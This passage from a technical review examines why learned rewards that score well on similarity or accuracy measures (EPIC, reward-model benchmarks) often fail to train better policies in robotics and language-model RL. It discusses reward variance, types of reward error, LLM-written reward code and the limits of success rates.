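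The resources needed for training are a real obstacle, but they had already trained policies on the true rewards to collect these trajectories. For the glucose result alone, six more training runs would cover both methods and all three repetitions. Even imperfect policies would show whether the rise in similarity from 0.27 to 0.85 leads to better treatment of the simulated patient.

Roy and colleagues also measure only similarity, but they use it to compare training losses. Papers on vision-language rewards propose increasingly complicated losses, and each tends to use its own model and data, so it is hard to tell what caused an improvement. Roy and colleagues therefore tested six losses with the same model and the same 132 expert trajectories from Meta-World.

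The simplest loss, a *triplet loss*, did best on average over the three test tasks. It requires a later picture in an expert's attempt to fit the instruction better than an earlier one, by a fixed margin. The table compares it with the losses of two well-known methods, R3M and LIV, which Roy and colleagues reproduced without some of their additional terms.

| Training loss | Pairwise accuracy | Value-order correlation |
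|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 47% | −0.18 |
| LIV | 52% | 0.34 |
| R3M | 66% | 0.61 |
| Triplet | 69% | 0.63 |

Roy and colleagues suggest that much of the apparent progress of recent methods may come from the data and models they use. Their controlled comparison is good evidence for this when progress is measured by similarity, but whether it also holds for policies is an open question. They acknowledge that high pairwise accuracy doesn't necessarily mean a reward can guide an agent to a goal, and they use value-order correlation to assess that ability. But they measure this correlation on recordings of experts, and a new policy begins with movements that no expert would make.

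The large difference between the original model and the triplet version may well matter for training. But the triplet loss leads R3M by only about 2.5 percentage points, and that lead disappears on the door-opening task. The experiments with trained policies give no reason to expect such a small lead to produce a better policy.

### Similarity gains and policy gains compared

| Study | Gain in similarity | Gain in the policy | Outcome measure |
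|---|---|---|---|
| Koussios and colleagues | EPIC distance from 0.43 to 0.28 on CartPole and from 0.34 to 0.31 on Reach | Faster learning on all four tasks; success instead of failure for some base models | True reward during training |
| Kim and colleagues | EPIC distance of 0.47 to 0.54 on Meta-World, against 0.56 to 0.62 for the closest other learned reward | Higher success than other learned rewards; on One Leg, 2.45 completed subtasks against 1.25 | Success rate; completed subtasks |
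| Rocamonde and colleagues, larger models | Steady fall in EPIC distance | Jump from 0% to 100% at the largest model | Success as judged by a person |
| Rocamonde and colleagues, neutral sentence | Lower EPIC distance on kneeling | None visible on three other poses | Success as judged by a person |
| *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* | None over successive iterations | Better policies | Benchmark score |
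| Hwang and colleagues | Similar win rate with up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations | No policy training; 45% to 59% less regret in the chosen trajectory | True reward of the best trajectory in a fixed set |
| Yang and colleagues | Faster fall in cross-entropy | No policy training; best trajectory found after fewer answers | True reward or user rating of the best trajectory in a fixed set |
| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | TAC from 0.27 to 0.85 on one glucose reward | No policy training | TAC |
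| Roy and colleagues | Pairwise accuracy from 47% to 69% | No policy training | Pairwise accuracy; value-order correlation |

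## Why can an accurate reward be a poor training signal?

A policy improves under a learned reward only if the reward ranks outcomes correctly and the learning algorithm can find the better outcomes in the time available. Accuracy and rank correlation measure only the ranking. A sparse ground-truth reward, for example, ranks outcomes correctly but may give an untrained robot nothing to learn from.

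Much of the theory and many of the experiments on this subject concern language models. In that setting, the policy is the language model, an action is a complete answer to a prompt, and a *reward model* scores each answer. The reward model is usually a network fitted to comparisons between answers.

### The same ranking with a different spread

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trace slow learning to low *reward variance*. This is the variance of the reward over the outcomes that the current policy produces:

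Var = E[(r(y) − V)²]

Here y is an outcome, r(y) is its reward, and V is the average reward under the current policy. The variance is high when outcomes that the policy often produces get clearly different rewards. Outcomes it hardly ever produces add almost nothing to it.

Suppose a robot's attempt to move the package can end in four ways, and two learned rewards give each outcome the following invented scores.

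| Outcome | Probability now | Wide reward | Narrow reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the package | Almost 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves it where it is | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| Throws it to the goal | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Pushes it to the goal | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

Both rewards run from 0 to 1 and rank the four outcomes correctly, so both have an accuracy of 100% and a TAC of 1. But nearly all of the narrow reward's range lies between breakage and the other outcomes, and this robot almost never breaks anything. So the narrow reward's variance is only 0.000084, which is 625 times smaller than the wide reward's variance of 0.0525.

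The gradient argument shows why this matters:

1. Suppose the policy assigns each outcome y a number θ(y) and chooses y with a probability π(y) proportional to exp(θ(y)). This is a *softmax* policy. Language models choose each piece of text in this way.
2. *Policy-gradient* methods change each θ(y) in proportion to its effect on the expected reward. That effect is π(y) × (r(y) − V).
3. The effect is close to zero if the outcome is very improbable or if its reward is close to the average. Under the narrow reward, one or the other is true of every outcome. In general, the squares of all these effects add up to no more than the variance.
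4. A small gradient might still grow quickly once training begins. Razin and colleagues prove that it can't, because low variance also makes the higher derivatives of the expected reward small.
5. The policy therefore hardly changes for a long time, and neither does its expected reward, whether one measures it with the learned reward or with the ground truth.

In the example, the initial gradient for the push is 0.06 under the wide reward and 0.0024 under the narrow one. The gaps between the three common outcomes are all 25 times smaller under the narrow reward, so learning takes 25 times as long.

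The theorem gives a lower limit on the time training needs to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount. This limit is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance, so it is about 8.5 times higher for the narrow reward. The true slowdown can be larger, as it is here. The theorem assumes very small training steps and exact gradients, whereas real training estimates the gradient from samples.

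Multiplying a reward by 10 multiplies its variance by 100, so Razin and colleagues bring all rewards to a common scale before comparing them. Stretching the narrow reward until its three common outcomes are as far apart as under the wide one would solve the problem only if its scores were exact. A learned reward contains errors, and stretching enlarges them along with the gaps. An error of 0.01 hardly matters under the wide reward, but it is as large as the narrow reward's gap between leaving the package and throwing it. EPIC can't detect this difference because it ignores scale. Computed on the three common outcomes alone, the EPIC distance between the two rewards is zero.

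Razin and colleagues prove two further results for policies that have a separate adjustable number for each possible output. First, for any initial policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward that makes the ground-truth reward rise arbitrarily slowly, and an almost wholly inaccurate one that makes it rise fast. The inaccurate reward scores one good output much higher than all the others, which it may rank wrongly. Its training time still depends on how often the initial policy produces that output. Second, which of two rewards is better can depend on the initial policy. For example, a reward that separates standing from falling gives a wide spread of scores to a robot that often falls and almost no spread to one that never does.

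### Accuracy on the policy's own outputs

A reward's accuracy depends on which pairs of outputs are used to test it. *On-policy accuracy* is the share of pairs it ranks correctly when the outputs are sampled from the policy to be trained. *Off-policy accuracy* uses outputs from other sources, such as a public data set of other models' answers.

Razin and colleagues trained five reward models for Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and varied the share of training prompts that came with on-policy pairs. They used a strong existing reward model as the ground truth, and made a sixth reward by compressing its scores while keeping their order. Then they trained Pythia on each of the six rewards and on the ground truth.

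| Reward | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, 100% on-policy data | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Learned, 75% | 0.62 | 66% | 73% |
| Learned, 50% | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Learned, 25% | 0.44 | 62% | 75% |
| Learned, 0% | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Compressed ground truth | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward raised the ground-truth reward much more slowly than training on less accurate rewards did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on a learned reward worked better than training on the ground truth. Over longer training, the policies trained on learned rewards stopped improving sooner, and some could get worse as they exploited errors in the reward.

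After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the rise in the training reward and 0.83 with the rise in the ground-truth reward. Accuracy correlated negatively with the ground-truth rise, at −0.28 on-policy and −0.51 off-policy. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the ground-truth rise, at 0.94.

The negative correlations don't mean that accuracy is harmful. Razin and colleagues point out that they deliberately included a perfectly accurate reward with low variance, and that other sets of reward models can give a different result. The five learned rewards can't separate the effect of variance from that of on-policy accuracy, because both rank these rewards in the same order. Someone who looked only at those five could conclude that on-policy accuracy was what mattered. The evidence that variance has its own effect comes from the compressed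 reward and the theorem. The learned rewards do show that off-policy accuracy can mislead, since it ranks them in nearly the reverse order.

High variance alone does not make a reward model a good training signal either. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every initial policy and produced the largest rise in the reward used for training. Because it was inaccurate, the ground-truth reward did not rise to match.

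### Errors that help, harm or make no difference

Accuracy also counts every wrong ranking equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) classifies errors by their effect on policy-gradient training.

| Error in the learned reward | Effect on the ground-truth reward |
|---|---|
| A bad outcome scores higher than the best one | Harmful: training may lead to the bad outcome |
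| A bad but common outcome scores above the policy's average, though below the best outcome | Harmful: can delay learning |
| An outcome gets a wrong score that is below the policy's average | Usually harmless, unless it is the best outcome |
| An outcome that the policy almost never produces gets a wrong score | Harmless within a limited training time |
| A mediocre outcome, more common than the best one, gets a low score | Can be beneficial: speeds up learning |

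The same gradient formula explains the beneficial error. The gradient for an outcome is its probability multiplied by its advantage over the average reward. Suppose that the wide reward is used again, but the robot now pushes the package in only 1% of attempts, throws it in 30% and leaves it in 69%. The average reward is 0.33. The gradient is 0.050 for the throw and 0.0067 for the push, so training strengthens the throw more than seven times as fast, although the push earns twice the reward. Now suppose that the learned reward wrongly gives the throw 0.25, the same as leaving the package. The gradient for the throw becomes slightly negative and training strengthens only the push, so the less accurate reward gives the better start.

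Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start. They also simulated a case in which the best output earned 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and three others −1. The policy began with a 50% chance of the mediocre output and a 5% to 15% chance of the best. When trained on the true rewards, it first concentrated on the mediocre output and stalled there, and the stall lasted longer when the best output was rarer at the start. When the mediocre output's reward was changed to −1, the policy learned the best one without stalling.

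The proof assumes that learning one output doesn't directly help or hinder learning another. But if two outputs are similar, moving towards the mediocre one can bring the policy closer to the best one. This matters for control, where dense rewards are useful because partial progress often leads to success. For example, a robot that has learned to stand behind the package is closer to pushing it, while one that has perfected its throw may have to unlearn that movement before it can learn to push.

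Shang and colleagues' guarantee that scoring errors on rare outcomes are harmless covers only limited training. For it to hold, the initial probability of the wrongly scored outcomes must be exponentially smaller for longer training. The guarantee is therefore consistent with the earlier example of 100 positions, in which one overrated position ruined the optimal policy, because that example assumed full optimisation.

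They turned the classification into a measure called *harm-aware accuracy*. It does not penalise a wrong ranking if all the worse answers score below the policy's current average reward, because training would not favour those answers anyway. To test the measure, they trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, running each combination three times. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the rise in the ground-truth reward better than ordinary accuracy did. But its rank correlation with that rise stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings, so knowing which errors can do harm in theory is not yet enough to choose a reward model reliably.

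### Selecting answers and training a policy

A reward model can be useful without training the policy. In *best-of-N* sampling, a fixed policy produces N answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Only the ranking of the answers matters, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward is always optimal for best-of-N sampling. If the robot in the first example could make 16 attempts and keep the best, it would have an 81% chance of at least one push, and both the wide and the narrow reward would select an attempt with a push if there was one.

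This helps to explain an uneven result in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,865 prompts on subjects such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Malik and colleagues scored 113 reward models on the benchmark, then used each model to choose one of 16 answers to each question from seven other tests. The models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the average scores of the answers they chose.

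They also trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on 17 of the reward models with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models with low benchmark scores tended to train weaker policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark all raised the policy's average to about 60.

Some reward models with high scores did much worse than this. In these cases the reward model and the policy came from different *lineages*, meaning that they started from different trained models, or the reward model had learned from prompts other than those used in PPO. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct often failed to improve the Tulu policy, even though Llama 3.1 Instruct and the Tulu policy descend from the same base model. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the gap between on-policy and off-policy data, and advise developers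 to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model within their own training set-up rather than reuse the finished model. The answers in the best-of-N test came from the same Tulu policy, so a difference in lineage seems to matter much less for selection than for training.

Shang and colleagues found an even weaker link between accuracy and training results. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, measured against their own ground truth, correlated negatively with the rise in the ground-truth reward. Accuracy on examples from the training prompts predicted that rise better, but still poorly. Their results for two of the reward models depended heavily on the policy.

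| | InternLM2-1.8B reward model | RM-Gemma-2B | The other 11 reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | 47% | 39% | 60% to 74% |
| Accuracy on training prompts | 83% | 78% | 79% to 86% |
| Rise in ground-truth reward, OLMo-2-1B | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.21 to 0.27 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.24 to 0.37 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −1.95 | 0.40 | 0.35 to 0.46 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −0.97 | 2.01 | 2.11 to 2.26 |

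The two reward models with the lowest scores on RewardBench 2 trained the best OLMo policies but the worst Qwen policies. After the smaller Llama policy was trained with the InternLM2 reward model, a GPT model preferred its answers to the untrained policy's less than 1% of the time, even though the reward model was 83% accurate on the training prompts. That accuracy was measured on other models' answers, so it was still off-policy in the sense used above.

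The other 11 reward models led to fairly similar policies, especially for Qwen, which agrees with the levelling-off that Malik and colleagues saw. Small differences then decide the order of the policies, so a high rank correlation is hard to reach. A benchmark may therefore be useful for excluding very poor reward models, as it would have been for Qwen, but its ranking of the rest means little.

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, report closer agreement between a benchmark and the performance of trained policies. Each pair in the benchmark contains two good answers to a question, but only one meets a particular user's known wishes. They ranked six reward models by accuracy on these pairs, used them for best-of-16 selection and for PPO, and had a larger language model judge the results by the user's wishes. The rank correlation between benchmark and outcome was 0.26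 for selection and 0.37 for PPO, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two earlier personalised benchmarks.

These correlations are still low, and with only six reward models a random ordering would often do as well. Ma and colleagues also report measures that give more weight to the top of the ranking, and their benchmark scores about 0.92 on one of them. But the earlier benchmarks, with rank correlations close to zero, still score 0.66 to 0.70 on that measure, so 0.92 is less impressive than it looks. Part of the advantage also comes from the study's design, because the policies answered the benchmark's own questions and the judge applied the same user wishes that were used to make the benchmark pairs. The result fits the finding that accuracy is a better guide when measured close to the task, but it doesn't establish that the benchmark can pick the best reward model for training.

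A reward can also guide a language model as it writes. *Reward-guided decoding* adds the reward model's score to the language model's own score for each possible next piece of text. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the combined score is higher for the answer that a user preferred. On a set of summaries, the reward model's accuracy and the combined score's accuracy had a rank correlation of only 0.08 to 0.31. One reward model was 77% accurate, but the combined score was right 50% to 55% of the time, less often than the language model alone (62% to 65%).

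They then had language models write titles for research abstracts and compared them with the researchers' own. With a 7-billion-parameter model, reward models whose accuracies differed by 20 points led to almost the same overlap in wording, about 46%. Showing the model similar examples of the researcher's earlier titles worked better, at 49%.

A likely reason is that most of these reward models were trained on complete answers but then used to score unfinished ones. A robot's reward must also score unfinished attempts, and it may rank finished ones correctly yet provide little information about which of the first few movements was right.

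### Accurate reward code that does not train

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in control. Its method infers reward code from demonstrations without a description of the task. A language model writes several reward functions, a program tests whether they give higher values to states from expert behaviour than to other states, and the language model revises the code using the states they misjudged. On 20 tasks in BabyAI, a grid world where an agent follows instructions such as opening a door of a given colour, the reward functions reached 100% accuracy on new states with only eight expert trajectories.

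The policies were less consistent. The table compares success rates on five of the tasks after 10 million steps of training.

| Task | Trained on the true sparse reward | Trained on the GRACE reward |
|---|---|---|
| Open two doors | 100% | 100% |
| Go to the red ball | 100% | 100% |
| Pick up an object at a given place | 21% | 26% |
| Open the matching door | 79% | 35% |
| Place an object between two others | 9% | 9% |

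Learned rewards with perfect accuracy scores trained policies with success rates from 9% to 100%. Policies trained with the true reward did nearly as badly on the last task, so we can infer little about the learned reward from the low success rate there. On the matching-door task, however, the true reward trained a much better policy than the learned reward did.

On the task with two doors, the first reward from GRACE was accurate, but the agent got stuck partway. Sapora and colleagues then showed the language model complete expert trajectories with the current reward at each step and told it to rewrite the code so that the reward rose steadily along them. With the revised code, the agent learned the task quickly.

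They attribute the first failure to a lack of shaping. This may not be the whole explanation, because the true reward was also unshaped and still led to 100% success. The accuracy test may also have missed an error in the learned reward. In BabyAI, Sapora and colleagues counted only the final state of each expert trajectory as good and compared it with states from a randomly initialised agent. Such an agent may rarely produce a half-finished state, such as one door open and the other closed, so a reward could pass the test and still overrate that state. This would be the second kind of harmful error in Shang and colleagues' classification.

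The theorem about reward variance applies only partly to such tasks, because it concerns a single score for a complete output. A reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure has a variance of p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success, so a policy that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has a variance of about 0.001. Strict potential-based shaping does not change the variance of returns from a given start, though it can still speed up learning. A one-off bonus for picking up a key can change the variance, because attempts that reach the key get a higher return than those that don't.

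### How rewards written by language models fail

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, studied such bonuses in MiniGrid, another set of grid worlds. A language model read a description of each task and wrote code that added rewards to the sparse one. In DoorKey-8×8, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It succeeded in 2% of episodes with the sparse reward alone and in 58% on average with bonuses written in a single attempt, though the standard deviation was 47 points. Nearly all of this variation came from the quality of the code rather than luck in training, since the standard deviation was 47.5 points between reward functions and only 0.3 points between training runs.

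They examined 49 faulty or doubtful reward functions from these and other tasks and labelled each by its main fault:

- In 23 functions the fault was *reward flooding*, a continuous payment that drowns out the reward for finishing. One function for DoorKey paid 0.02 for every step forward. If reaching the goal pays 1, then 50 steps in any direction pay as much. The agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time.
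- In 17 functions the code misread the environment. Some confused the numbers that stand for actions, and others used information that did not exist.
- Only one function had bonuses that were clearly too small to guide the agent. The other eight were mixed or unclear.

Rewards with too little variance were thus rare in this sample, and most of the rewards failed because they rewarded the wrong behavior. Reward flooding can even produce high variance, since an agent that walks a lot receives much more reward than one that stands still. This failure is the counterpart, in control tasks, of the one seen with RM-Gemma-2B, whose policies scored well on the training reward without a matching gain in the ground truth. The researchers assigned the labels themselves, and the sample contains only functions that they had sent back for revision. The code came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from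 2025, so stronger models may make fewer errors about an environment.

Wang and colleagues had the language model revise its code after short training runs. The prompt listed common faults and added a specific warning if, for example, the average reward was high but success was rare. Success rose to 98% on DoorKey-8×8 and from 31% to 87% on KeyCorridor, a harder task. With only the success rate and average reward in the prompt, success on KeyCorridor reached 12%. With the list of faults but no specific warnings, it reached 71%, so the list seems to account for most of the gain.

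Bonuses can also make a task harder to learn. In FourRooms, where the agent must find a goal in one of four connected rooms, the sparse reward alone led to 27% success. Success fell to 20% with bonuses from the language model (23% after revision) and to 18% with bonuses designed by people. In a small version of DoorKey, the sparse reward already led to almost 100% success, and bonuses written in one attempt reduced it to 85%. A dense reward is therefore worth the risk mainly when the sparse reward fails.

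Written instructions often have several parts, and rewarding each part separately makes the reward denser. Shang and colleagues tested this with language models that had to meet two requirements in each answer, such as beginning with a verb. A partial reward gave 0.5 for each requirement met, and an all-or-nothing reward gave 1 only if the answer met both. When the policy already met one requirement much more often than the other, the partial reward sometimes led it to learn only the easier one. The all-or-nothing reward could lead it to learn both, but not reliably. In one such setting, the policy learned both requirements in about half of the training runs and neither in the rest. When the two requirements were about equally hard at the start, both rewards usually worked.

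There were exceptions in which the policy learned both requirements quickly under the partial reward, although one was much harder at first. In these cases, the all-or-nothing reward failed because the policy almost never met both requirements by chance. Whether a reward should give credit for partial success therefore depends on the starting policy, so it can't be decided only by comparing the reward with the ground truth.

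## What does a success rate leave out?

A success rate records only whether each episode succeeded, so two rewards can train policies that behave quite differently but succeed equally often. *SPECOLA* (2026), which presents a tool for checking robots against written specifications, cites an objection by Kress-Gazit and colleagues that success rates give little information about how well a robot moves or how it fails. If a closer reward doesn't raise the success rate, the policy may still have changed in ways the rate doesn't measure.

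### When every policy passes or every policy fails

Once a policy's success rate reaches 100%, a better reward can't raise it. Lee and colleagues used four kinds of reward to train policies for 12 tabletop tasks from ManiSkill, a benchmark with a simulated robot arm. On two of the tasks, pushing and pulling a cube, all four rewards led to 100% success, even the sparse one, which is given only for completing the task. On six of the 12 tasks, Eureka's rewards and those from the team's own method, the Reward Design Agent, both produced policies with 100% success.

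At the other extreme, a task can be so hard that no policy succeeds. A simulated humanoid didn't learn to open a door and walk through it with any of the four rewards. A success rate of 0% doesn't distinguish a policy that reaches the handle from one that falls over at the start. A near miss also counts as a failure. In one episode of the package task, the robot pushed the box close to the goal and stopped, but the box wasn't within the 0.1 m required for success.

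Counting completed stages can recover some of this information. *RoboEval* (Wang, Ung and colleagues, 2025) tested six policies on eight simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. Three of the policies never lifted a tray, but their average progress through the stages of the task was 35%, 46% and 47%. On a box-packing task, three policies succeeded in 0%, 2% and 4% of episodes, and their progress was 7%, 12% and 27%. The policies learned from demonstrations, so the experiment does not compare rewards, but it shows how much a policy could improve before its success rate changed. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that graded scores can also tell two policies apart in fewer trials.

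### Speed, smoothness and safety

Policies with similar success rates can also differ in how they move. The table compares two policies from RoboEval with people who controlled the robot remotely on the box-packing task. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, so jittery movement has high jerk.

| | π0.5 | ACT | People (successful attempts only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 54% | 48% | n/a |
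| Distance moved by the hands | 4.6 m | 1.7 m | 1.3 m |
| Jerk | 27.6 m/s³ | 6.8 m/s³ | 28.2 m/s³ |
| Collisions of the robot with itself, per episode | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The success rates of π0.5 and ACT are within each other's margin of error, but π0.5 moved with four times the jerk and its hands travelled 2.7 times as far. Across all eight tasks, the policy with the highest success rate was best in only 34 of 104 comparisons on other measures.

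It is harder to decide which of the two policies moved better. The people were by far the most efficient, yet their movements had as much jerk as π0.5's. Wang and colleagues attribute the policies' low jerk to smoothing in how they generate actions, not to better control, and note that people who steer a robot remotely make many small corrections. ACT's shorter distance is therefore stronger evidence in its favor than its lower jerk.

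Measures of quality can also mislead. A robot that fails because it barely moves will score well on smoothness, so *Beyond Task Success* (2026) counts such failures separately. *PRM-as-a-Judge* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing only successful episodes, and finds clear differences in efficiency and in how often the robot undoes its own progress. But comparing only successes favours policies that succeed only when everything goes well. Suppose one policy completes 20 easy episodes cleanly, and another completes the same 20 just as cleanly plus 60 hard ones with awkward recoveries. The second policy is more useful, but its successes have a lower average quality.

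Safety is easier to combine with success. *SafeStage* (2026) records for each episode whether the robot completed the task and whether it broke a safety condition, and divides the success rate into two parts:

success rate = safe success rate + unsafe success rate

Two policies can both succeed in 80% of episodes but differ in how often they break the safety condition while succeeding. If one does so in 5% of all episodes and the other in 30%, their safe success rates are 75% and 50%. The violation rate alone would not be enough either, because a robot that hardly acts seldom breaks a rule.

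### Passing for a moment

A success rate also depends on when success is checked. *SOLE-R1* counts an attempt as successful if it passes at any moment, so its success rate doesn't show whether a reward has taught the robot to keep its grip on a cube.

Long episodes make this rule more lenient. Suppose a flailing robot has a 1% chance of meeting the condition at any given step. If the steps were independent, its chance of meeting the condition at least once in 100 steps would be

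1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63

Successive steps are not independent, so the true chance would be lower, but still well above 1%. Testing only the last step has the opposite fault, since a robot that holds the cube for 99 steps and then slips would fail. *Beyond Task Success* records the highest reward, the final reward and the time of the first success, which together can show that the robot picked up the cube and then dropped it.

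### Comparing only the end of training

With a better reward, an agent may learn the same final policy in less time. *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Goyal, Niekum and Mooney, 2019) measured learning speed and final performance on 15 tasks from the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal position and 0 otherwise. The method added a second reward based on an instruction such as "Jump over the skull while going to the left".

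A neural network looked at the instruction and at how often the agent had used each action so far, and estimated the probability that the two were related. The potential φ was this probability minus the probability that they were unrelated, and the added reward was

R_lang = γφ(now) − φ(one step earlier)

This is potential-based shaping, so the EPIC distance between the rewards with and without language is zero if the state includes the record of past actions. In that case, EPIC can't detect any benefit from the instruction.

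The benefit appeared during training. After 500,000 steps, agents with the language reward had completed 1,529 episodes on average, against 903 without it. They had passed 903 after about 358,000 steps. Goyal and colleagues measured learning speed by the area under the curve of successful episodes. Learning was significantly faster with language on 11 tasks, significantly slower on one, and not significantly different on three. They then ran the final policies without further training, and those trained with language were significantly better on only eight tasks. On at least three tasks, the instruction sped up learning without significantly improving the final policy, and a comparison of final success rates would have missed this benefit.

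### Success without following the instruction

The study by Lee and colleagues offers the most direct comparison between completing a task and following an instruction. They used the 12 ManiSkill tasks, which range from pushing a cube to plugging in a charger, and four tasks from HumanoidBench, a benchmark with a simulated humanoid. In those four, the humanoid has to push an object, deliver a package, open a door, or catch a basketball and throw it into the basket. ManiSkill's task descriptions served as instructions. HumanoidBench has no task descriptions, so the researchers wrote instructions based on the official task definitions.

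They measured each policy's success rate with the benchmark's own yes-or-no test. To measure the *alignment rate*, they recorded five videos of each policy and gave them, with the instruction, to GPT-4.1, a vision-language model. It rated each video four times from 1 (completely incorrect) to 5 (all actions and goals performed as intended). Three training runs per task gave 60 ratings, which they averaged and converted to a scale from 0 to 1. They say they converted the average by dividing by 5, but the lowest possible result would then be 0.2, and some of their results are 0, so a rating of 1 presumably counts as 0.

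Eureka and the Reward Design Agent used the same language model (GPT-5), the same instructions and the same amount of training. The main difference was that Eureka revised its reward code from numbers alone, while the Reward Design Agent also analysed videos.

| Reward | ManiSkill success | ManiSkill alignment | HumanoidBench success | HumanoidBench alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Design Agent | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
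| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Dense reward by the benchmark's designers | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Sparse reward | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

For the designers' rewards on HumanoidBench, the paper's text gives a success rate of 0.08 and an alignment rate of 0.25, but its figure gives 0.05 and 0.16. The figure's numbers are probably correct, because they match the averages of the individual task results. Either way, these rewards did much worse than the two automated methods.

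On HumanoidBench, success rate and alignment rate rank the methods differently, and the package task shows why. Eureka's policies delivered the package in 95% of episodes and the Reward Design Agent's in 100%, but their alignment rates were 0.29 and 0.67, respectively. Eureka's robot threw the package instead of pushing it.

The Reward Design Agent also began with a poor solution. Within the first two rounds of revision, its policy reached a success rate of 1.0, but the alignment rate was still 0.30 because the robot pushed the box by leaning on it. Later rounds raised alignment to 0.68. A search that ranks rewards only by success could not have ranked these later versions higher, because success was already at its maximum.

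A ManiSkill task shows a similar gap. Three of the four rewards trained the arm to stand a peg upright with 100% success. But the alignment rate was 1.00 for the Reward Design Agent, 0.96 for the designers' reward and only 0.46 for Eureka.

The size of the advantage is less certain than it appears from these numbers. The Reward Design Agent selects rewards using GPT-5's scores for videos of the trained policies, and GPT-4.1 gives the final ratings. Lee and colleagues used a different model for the evaluation to reduce bias, but both models judge videos against the same instruction and may overlook the same mistakes. Eureka had no access to this kind of feedback, so the alignment rate favours the Reward Design Agent, whose selection process is more like the evaluation. No people rated the videos as a check.

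The basketball task gives a specific reason for doubt, because the Reward Design Agent's policies had a perfect alignment rate of 1.00 there but a success rate of 0. The top rating requires the robot to achieve the goal, so the judge seems to have missed that the ball never went in. The researchers observed that the reward for catching the ball discouraged the robot from learning to throw it. This task alone accounts for more than half of the Reward Design Agent's lead over Eureka in alignment on HumanoidBench. On the other three tasks, the average alignment rates are 0.60 for the Reward Design Agent and 0.46 for Eureka.

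The package task is better evidence because its success rates are nearly equal and the difference between throwing and pushing is easy to see. The researchers also tested the video analysis by adding it to Eureka for two tasks, the package and the charger. In this test, Eureka already started each round from the previous round's best policy. Adding the video analysis raised average alignment from 0.35 to 0.82 and success from 0.55 to 0.83, so better feedback about the robot's behaviour also improved completion, at least on these two tasks.

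### Instructions about how to do a task

*Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) studies instructions about how to do a task. In one example, a household robot carries apples and eggs to a sink. The user wants it to alternate between the two and to keep away from a stool whenever it fetches or delivers an egg.

An ordinary reward r(s, a) depends on the state and the action. If the state does not record which item the robot delivered last, picking up an apple earns the same reward after an apple as after an egg, so no such reward can express a preference for alternating. Qian and colleagues therefore have a language model write two reward functions:

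- The high-level reward r_H(o⁻, s, o) depends on the previous subtask o⁻ and the next one o, so it can favour an egg after an apple.
- The low-level reward r_L(s, o, a) depends on the current subtask, so it can penalise going near the stool only when the subtask involves an egg.

Both are added to the reward for completing the task. For comparison, the same language model wrote ordinary "flat" rewards from the same wishes. It produced 24 candidates of each kind for each of three simulated environments. Among the policies that completed the task, the researchers used hand-written rewards to measure how many followed the user's wishes as well as possible.

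| Environment | What the user wants besides completion | Flat reward | Two-level reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue World | Deliver all supplies of one type before starting on another; avoid danger zones while carrying supplies | 12.5% | 69.2% |
| Household | Alternate apples and eggs; avoid the stool on trips for an egg | 0% | 62.5% |
| Kitchen | Chop the vegetables in a given order | 10% | 92.9% |

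Every policy in this comparison completed its task, so a completion test would have rated them equally. However, the percentages come from small groups. The 12.5% is probably one policy out of eight, and the 69.2% is probably nine out of 13. In the first two environments, the flat reward also lacked information it needed, and adding the last delivered item to the state might have reduced the gap. The kitchen is a fairer test because a flat reward can express the chopping order there. But the reward has to use coordinates to identify what the robot is chopping, and only one candidate did this correctly.

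In the household environment, policies trained with the flat rewards were worse at avoiding the stool than policies trained only to complete the task, with no instruction. The average score for avoiding the stool, where higher is better, was −35.2 with the flat rewards, −23.4 with task-only training and −3.8 with the two-level rewards. The flat rewards penalised the robot for being near the stool only when it picked up or put down an item, so it could pass close to the stool on the way without penalty.

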